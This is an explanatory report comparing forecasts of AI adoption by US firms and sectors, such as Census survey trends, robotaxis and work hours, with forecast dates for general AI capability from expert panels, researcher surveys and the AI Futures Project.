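Few firms report that AI has changed how many people they employ so far. In the Census Bureau's survey of late 2025 and early 2026, 2.3% of firms said AI had increased their total employment in the previous six months, 2.0% said it had decreased it and 95.7% reported no change, according to Tabarrok. The answers two years earlier were almost the same (2.8%, 2.6% and 94.6%), although far fewer firms used AI then.

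Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI in more functions, and those investing more in the changes it requires, were more likely to report job cuts. After allowing for those two factors, firms whose workers used AI for more tasks were not more likely to report cuts. This fits the distinction between adoption and diffusion, but it is a correlation, and firms that were already planning cuts may have bought AI as part of the plan.

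Yotzov and colleagues asked executives about the previous three years. More than 90% reported that AI had no effect on employment at their firm, and 89% reported no effect on productivity, measured as sales per employee. These percentages appear to include the 31% of firms that don't use AI. If every reported productivity effect came from a firm that does, about 16% of firms using AI (11 / 69) had seen one. That is still a small minority, but the executives who used AI themselves averaged only 1.5 hours a week.

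The same executives expected larger effects over the next three years, with AI raising productivity by 1.4% and reducing employment by 0.7%. American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25%, which is still only about 0.75% a year. Workers in the United States expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%, so workers and executives disagree even about the direction of the effect on jobs.

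Small-business owners were much more positive than the executives. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 93% of AI users reported a positive impact, and 74% mentioned efficiency and time savings. Both groups could be right. An owner who finishes the accounts an hour earlier has benefited from AI, but sales per employee stay the same unless the business uses that hour to produce or sell something.

### Fitting a curve to the Census figures

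It is tempting to extend the Census series and read off the date when half of firms will use AI. The usual tool is the logistic curve, an S-shape that starts slowly, climbs fastest in the middle and levels off at a ceiling:

*S*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r* × (*t* − *t*₀)))

*S* is the share of firms using AI at time *t*, *K* is the ceiling, *r* is the growth rate and *t*₀ is the date when the share reaches half the ceiling. Rearranging the formula turns the curve into a straight line:

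ln(*S* / (*K* − *S*)) = *r* × (*t* − *t*₀)

If the ceiling *K* is fixed, two points are enough to draw the whole logistic curve. Suppose that every firm will eventually use AI, so *K* is 100%. On the old Census question, the share of firms using AI was 3.7% in September 2023 and about 10% when the series ended in September 2025. The log-odds of adoption therefore rose from ln(3.7 / 96.3) = −3.26 to ln(10 / 90) = −2.20, or by 0.53 a year. At that rate they reach zero, where half of firms use AI, about 4.1 years later, in late 2029.

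On the new question, the rounded figures are 18% in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. The log-odds rise from −1.516 to −1.266 in eight months, or 0.376 a year. At that rate, they reach zero (equivalent to 50%) about 3.4 years after July 2026, which is also late 2029.

A lower ceiling delays both dates:

| Ceiling | Old question reaches 50% | New question reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of firms | Late 2029 | Late 2029 |
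| 80% | Spring 2030 | Spring 2030 |
| 60% | Mid-2031 | Spring 2031 |
| 50% or less | Never | Never |

It is too early to tell from the data where adoption will level off, because the lower part of the curve looks much the same whether the ceiling is 60% or 100%. Some firms may never use AI, and the most common reason non-users gave the Census was that it didn't apply to their business. The OECD projects that about 45% of firms in its member countries will use AI by 2030, slightly less than these curves imply for the United States.

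The curves for the old and new measures both pass 50% in late 2029, but at least one of them must be wrong. Any firm that uses AI to produce goods or services also uses it in a business function, so the old measure can never be higher than the new one. Yet the old measure's curve is steeper, which would put it above the new one from 2030 onwards.

The dates also depend heavily on which two points go into the calculation. The table below uses the exact figures from Kent Applied's record, with a ceiling of 100%.

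| Surveys used | Share of firms using AI | Half of firms by |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2025 and 3 May 2026 | 17.3% and 19.5% | October 2030 |
| 16 November 2025 and 26 July 2026 | 17.3% and 21.8% | August 2029 |
| 16 November 2025 and 4 October 2026 | 17.3% and 24.6% | December 2028 |
| 26 July and 4 October 2026 | 21.8% and 24.6% | February 2028 |
| All 24 surveys up to 4 October 2026 | 17.2% to 24.6% | Early 2029 |

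Simply using unrounded figures brings the projected date for reaching 50% forward by about three months, and moving the second point from July to October brings it forward by another eight. Between two surveys in early 2026, the share fell from 18.9% to 17.5%, and a curve through those two points would never reach 50%. The fit to all 24 surveys is better because it averages out such fluctuations, but it still covers less than a year and a small part of the curve. Growth was faster in the second half of that period, but it's impossible to tell from these figures whether that will last.

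Firms' own plans may be a better guide over short periods. TechInformed (2026) reports that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared the share of firms expecting to use AI within six months with the share that later did. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected use to grow by more than 25%, but it grew by only 14%. Their forecasts were much closer by the end of 2025, when just over 20% expected to use AI, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

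## Forecast dates for sector adoption and general capability

Firms' plans reach only about six months ahead, so later dates have to come from forecasters. Some forecast how widely people will use AI, and others forecast what it will be able to do. Comparing the two kinds of date shows how much time sectors might have to adopt specialised tools before a general system could do the same work.

### Work hours in 2030

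The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP (unrelated to the theorem-proving system of the same name). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the survey's first three rounds. The panel has 339 experts from computer science, economics, AI companies and policy, as well as members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments.

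The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, compared with 10% for the median member of the public. The median expert also gave a 25% chance that the figure would be below 9%.

Murphy and colleagues compare the 18% with a baseline of 4.1% for November 2024, but the experts saw a baseline of 2% when they answered. Both baselines come from a working paper by the economists behind the Real-Time Population Survey. The first version gave a range of 0.5% to 3.5%, with a midpoint of 2%, which the economists called "highly speculative", as CFO Dive reports. A later version by Bick, Blandin and Deming gives 1% to 5%. The version that Murphy and colleagues cite gives 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%.

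The experts had ninefold growth in mind, from a baseline of 2% to 18%. From the revised baseline of 4.1%, use has to grow a little over fourfold for them to be right. The revision also casts some doubt on the 18%. If they had seen the newer figure, experts who were thinking in multiples would have answered about 37% (9 × 4.1), while those who were adding percentage points would have said about 20% (4.1 + 16). According to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a prediction-market page based on the LEAP question, the panel's median for 2025 was 4%, a level the United States had already passed in 2024 on the revised estimate.

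Reaching 18% will probably depend more on heavier use by current users than on new users. Bick and colleagues found in 2026 that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But fewer than 3% of job tasks were done with AI by at least half of the people doing them.

### Taxis, private cars and trucks

LEAP's median expert expected autonomous vehicles to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030. The share was 0.27% in the last quarter of 2024, so it would have to grow 74-fold in six years, doubling roughly every year. The median superforecaster expected only 8%. Between 2024 and early 2026, Waymo's rides grew faster than the experts' forecast requires, but in California they grew by only 50% in the year to September 2026. Unless growth there picks up again, the experts' forecast can be met only if new cities make up the difference.

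The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), written with the consultancy BCG, forecasts slower change because of remaining technical, operational and regulatory problems. It notes that early forecasts put mass adoption in the 2020s. It predicts that most new private cars will assist their drivers rather than replace them through 2035 and beyond. It also predicts that large robotaxi services will stay limited to selected cities for a decade, and that driverless trucks will spread first on long-haul and medium-distance routes between depots.

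Maria Alonso, who leads the Forum's work on autonomous systems, said in IAA Mobility's *Interview with Dr. Maria Alonso* that she expects 20 to 40 cities to have large-scale robotaxi services in 2030 and 40 to 80 by 2035, mostly in the United States and China. StartUs Insights' *Future of Autonomous Vehicles* forecasts that driverless trucks will make up nearly 30% of new US truck sales for depot-to-depot routes by 2035, but gives no source for the figure.

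The robotaxi forecast may be too low. Waymo was already in 15 US cities in October 2026 and Baidu in 30 cities, though Baidu was only testing in some of them. How close this is to the 2030 figure depends on what counts as large-scale, since only six of Waymo's service areas had at least 200 cars.

The forecast for private cars looks more likely to hold. The International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles* reports that carmakers are moving away from Level 3 systems, which can take over the driving but sometimes hand it back, and putting more effort into "Level 2+" systems, which assist a driver who stays responsible. A city could therefore have driverless taxis ten years or more before most of its residents can buy a driverless car.

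### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

The best-known dates for general capability come from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023, which repeated many questions from a 2016 survey. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked about two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor" when they can do the same for every occupation. Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. For both milestones, the researchers told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

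| Milestone | 10% chance by, 2023 survey | Even odds by, 2023 survey | Even odds by, 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

As in 2016, the forecast date for occupations is much later than the one for tasks, even though occupations consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why, but they suggest several possible reasons.

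The task and occupation questions differed in their instructions and context. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupation question, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific difficult jobs may have made automation in general seem further away.

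The word "occupation" may also have made some respondents think of physical work more than "task" did. Or, despite the instruction, they may have answered about when employers would use the machines. In that case, part of the 69-year gap is a forecast of slow adoption, but the answers don't show how much.

The dates by which respondents gave the two milestones a 10% chance are only ten years apart, so most of the gap between the forecasts comes from how much weight people gave to very distant dates, which are also the hardest to judge. The date for tasks combines answers to two wordings of the question. Respondents asked for a year gave a 50% chance of reaching the milestone within about 17 years, while the answers of those asked for a probability implied 34 years.

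Researchers still expected mathematics to come late. They thought machines would need 17 years to be able to wire a new house and 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top journals. AI has since made much more visible progress on proofs than on wiring, so these forecasts seem to repeat the 2016 mistake of judging a task by how hard people find it.

AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, did another in 2024, but its *FAQ* on the method says the results were still to come. The 2023 dates predate several generations of models.

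### The expert panel's date for AGI

LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. In each occupation, it must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

In April and May 2026, the median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

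An expert who held exactly these views would therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5), not 50%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8), which falls between 2050 and 2065. A straight line between those two points gives about 2057. This estimate is rough because the medians come from many people, and no single expert need hold all of them.

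LEAP's standard leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost, so in those respects it is easier to meet than the 2023 survey's standard for every task. It is harder in other respects, because the system must be for sale and most of the panel must agree that it qualifies. A product that met the other requirements in 2045 might not convince most of the panel until years later.

The same survey round also asked about a nearer milestone, METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts saw even odds of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and the superforecasters saw even odds by 2028. Both forecasts now look cautious, as does the one for 2026.

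### From automated coder to automated researcher

The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, gives much earlier dates, but for different milestones. One is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

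Two of the reasons were revised estimates. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one.

METR reported a horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026. If a year is 2,000 working hours, a one-year horizon is about 9.3 doublings away. At four months per doubling, that would take 37 months, until mid-2029. A three-year horizon at the old doubling time would take 60 months, until 2031. Kokotajlo's date is earlier than both, so it requires the doublings to speed up or companies to have better models than METR had measured.

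By August the group had become less comfortable with this method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, note that nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at leading companies, using the speed-up minus one. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, this figure is 0.5, and doubling it three times would make them 2, 3 and then 5 times as fast. The forecast date is when the speed-up reaches the level they associate with an automated coder. Switching methods made their dates only slightly earlier.

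The larger change came in November, after METR published an estimate of the pace of progress inside Anthropic. METR put progress at about twice the historical rate, said anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had previously given such a system only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

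Outsiders can't check most of the evidence for that change. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data because releasing it could have helped competitors. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The estimate also rests on well-specified tests, and AI may improve faster on those than on less clearly defined work.

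Using figures from OpenAI and Google, Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) finds that the real research tasks AI completes inside these companies are far shorter than the forecasts assume. The length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. This is a good reason to distrust dates based on task length alone, but a much weaker reason to doubt that AI is already speeding up research.

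Even people who take short timelines seriously disagree about whether a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance below 50%, but not far below. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

An AI could reach any of these milestones without being generally capable. For example, it could replace every programmer at Anthropic and still be unable to run a care home. The forecasters expect broader systems to follow quickly because automated research would speed up work on everything else.

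### What economists expect AI to change

Economists have mostly forecast growth and jobs, so it has been hard to tell whether modest predictions reflect doubts about AI or about how fast an economy can absorb it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey that separates these doubts. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public forecast AI progress and then its economic effects, once based on their own expectations of progress and once assuming rapid progress.

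In the survey's moderate scenario for 2030, AI can do coding tasks that would take a person five days, run research laboratories semi-autonomously and manage complex business roles. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms all software engineers and runs businesses as well as a highly competent chief executive, while robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. Economists gave the moderate scenario a 47% chance of being the closest match in 2030 and the rapid one 14%. These add up to 61%, almost the same as the AI experts' combined 62%.

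Economists nonetheless expected the economy to stay close to its historical trend:

| Economists' forecasts | On their own view of AI progress | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Annual growth of US GDP | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Real GDP in 2050 | $43.7 trillion | $54.7 trillion |
| Labour force participation in 2050 | 58% | 55% |

Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in 2025. In the rapid scenario, the economists attributed about half of the fall in participation, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. They expected the richest 10% to own 80% of US wealth by 2050. They were very unsure about economic growth in that scenario, with 80% ranges from 1% to 7% a year.

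Economists and AI experts largely agree about capability, so the modest growth forecasts must come mainly from expectations about what happens after a system works. Economists pointed to the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, sectors where people remain the bottleneck, and the time needed to build power plants and data centres. They also expected an ageing population and trade conflicts to offset some of the gains.

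A reader of the summary objected that economists treat AI as a way to speed up existing work, when robots could remove the need for facilities and work shifts designed around people. That change would resemble the one in the factories that put a motor on every machine. This is a reason to expect a large effect eventually, but it doesn't mean the rebuilding would be quick.

The 14% isn't comparable with a better-known figure from LEAP, whose experts seemed to give a "rapid" scenario a 23% chance by 2030. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the report now describes the 23% as the share of panellists whom the average expert expects to choose that scenario in 2030. An expert who was certain that 2030 would be a borderline case, with a quarter of the panel choosing "rapid", would answer 25% without thinking that a majority was at all likely to choose it.

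According to the trade site HCAMag, the economists also expected job growth to be strongest in personal care, health care, personal services and protective services, in both their baseline and the rapid scenario. They expected jobs that involve processing, recording and scheduling information to do worst. This is consistent with the adoption figures, which are highest where people work with text and numbers.

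### The two sets of dates together

| Year | Adoption | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | – | Superhuman AI researcher likely, without a deliberate slowdown (Lifland and colleagues) |
| Mid-2028 | – | Automated coder (Kokotajlo's median in April 2026) |
| 2030 | AI assists with 18% of US work hours and drives 20% of ride-hailing trips (LEAP); 20 to 40 cities with large robotaxi services (World Economic Forum) | 14% chance that the rapid scenario fits best (economists) |
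| 2035 | 40 to 80 robotaxi cities; most new private cars still need a driver (World Economic Forum) | – |
| 2047 | – | Even odds that machines can do every task (2023 survey) |
| 2050 | – | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 (LEAP experts' median) |
| 2116 | – | Even odds that machines can do every occupation (2023 survey) |

These adoption forecasts end in 2035, while most of the capability forecasts for general systems start a decade later. The adoption dates also mark intermediate stages of adoption, such as AI assisting with 18% of work hours in 2030.

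A specialised tool that first worked at the end of 2026 would come into routine use around the end of 2029 at the pace of adoption in radiology, and in late 2039 at the pace in driving. Both dates fall after Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher and well before LEAP's forecast date for AGI. If the fast forecasts are right, a general system could be available while most sectors have few specialised tools, and many sectors might skip those tools. Under the slow forecasts, even a sector as difficult as driving has time to adopt a specialised tool and replace it with a better one.

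If general AI capability arrives earlier, adoption doesn't move forward by the same amount in sectors that need approval and new procedures. According to the logistic curves fitted to the Census data, half of US firms will be using AI by around 2029, but that figure includes firms that use it very lightly.

The true gap between capability and adoption may be larger than these dates imply, because forecasters have mostly expected capability to arrive later than it did. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and found that both superforecasters and subject experts had underestimated AI progress. Todd found that superforecasters did worst over the following period and that leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, with developments they expected in six months typically taking six to 18 months.

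Forecasts of adoption, by contrast, have tended to be too early, as with driverless cars in the 2020s and Hinton's prediction about radiologists. If both patterns continue, general capability will arrive earlier than survey respondents expect, and sectors will take longer than forecast to adopt it. However, there is less evidence on adoption forecasts, and it comes largely from physical or regulated work. Firms' latest forecasts of their own AI use were also about right.

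### Which use comes first

Forecast dates for general capability and adoption do not show which use of AI will first greatly change society. *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares three possible paths.

In the "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects until a breakthrough lets it improve itself very quickly, and extremely capable systems arrive in a world much like today's. In the "turbocharged economy", systems that can do steadily larger tasks drive growth in many sectors, make some people very rich and put others out of work before the intelligence explosion happens. In "epistemics first", AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate before systems that act independently on large tasks are common.

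The first path matches the fast forecasts, and the second matches the slow ones. The third is easy to miss in a timeline of adoption rates, because a technology can matter without having many direct users. Forethought gives the example of automated forecasting, which a few journalists might consult and millions might read about, as satellite data reaches people through weather forecasts. AI can also spread inside products people already have, as spam filters did in email.

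Forethought doubts the silent path because existing systems already seem close to some important uses and technologies rarely improve in one huge jump. It also argues that adoption can be sudden once a product becomes reliable or cheap enough, and notes that smartphones and automated translation went from niche to widespread in under a decade. METR's later report on Anthropic makes the silent path more plausible, because it suggests that AI is speeding up AI research while most firms still don't use AI. But chatbots already had about a billion weekly users by then, so AI would have had some effect on the world before an explosion in 2027.

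To predict the order, Forethought would compare what each use requires technically, how much money and attention it attracts, how long it takes to deploy, and whether one use depends on another. AI research can deploy new models quickly because the companies that build them can use them the same day. Household robots take longer because someone has to manufacture, deliver and maintain them.

People can also change the order in which AI tools and more capable systems come into use. Forethought suggests speeding up tools that help people understand events and coordinate, so they are in use before much more capable systems arrive. Governments and AI companies could also slow development of the most advanced systems, which is why Lifland and colleagues attach a condition to their 2027 date.
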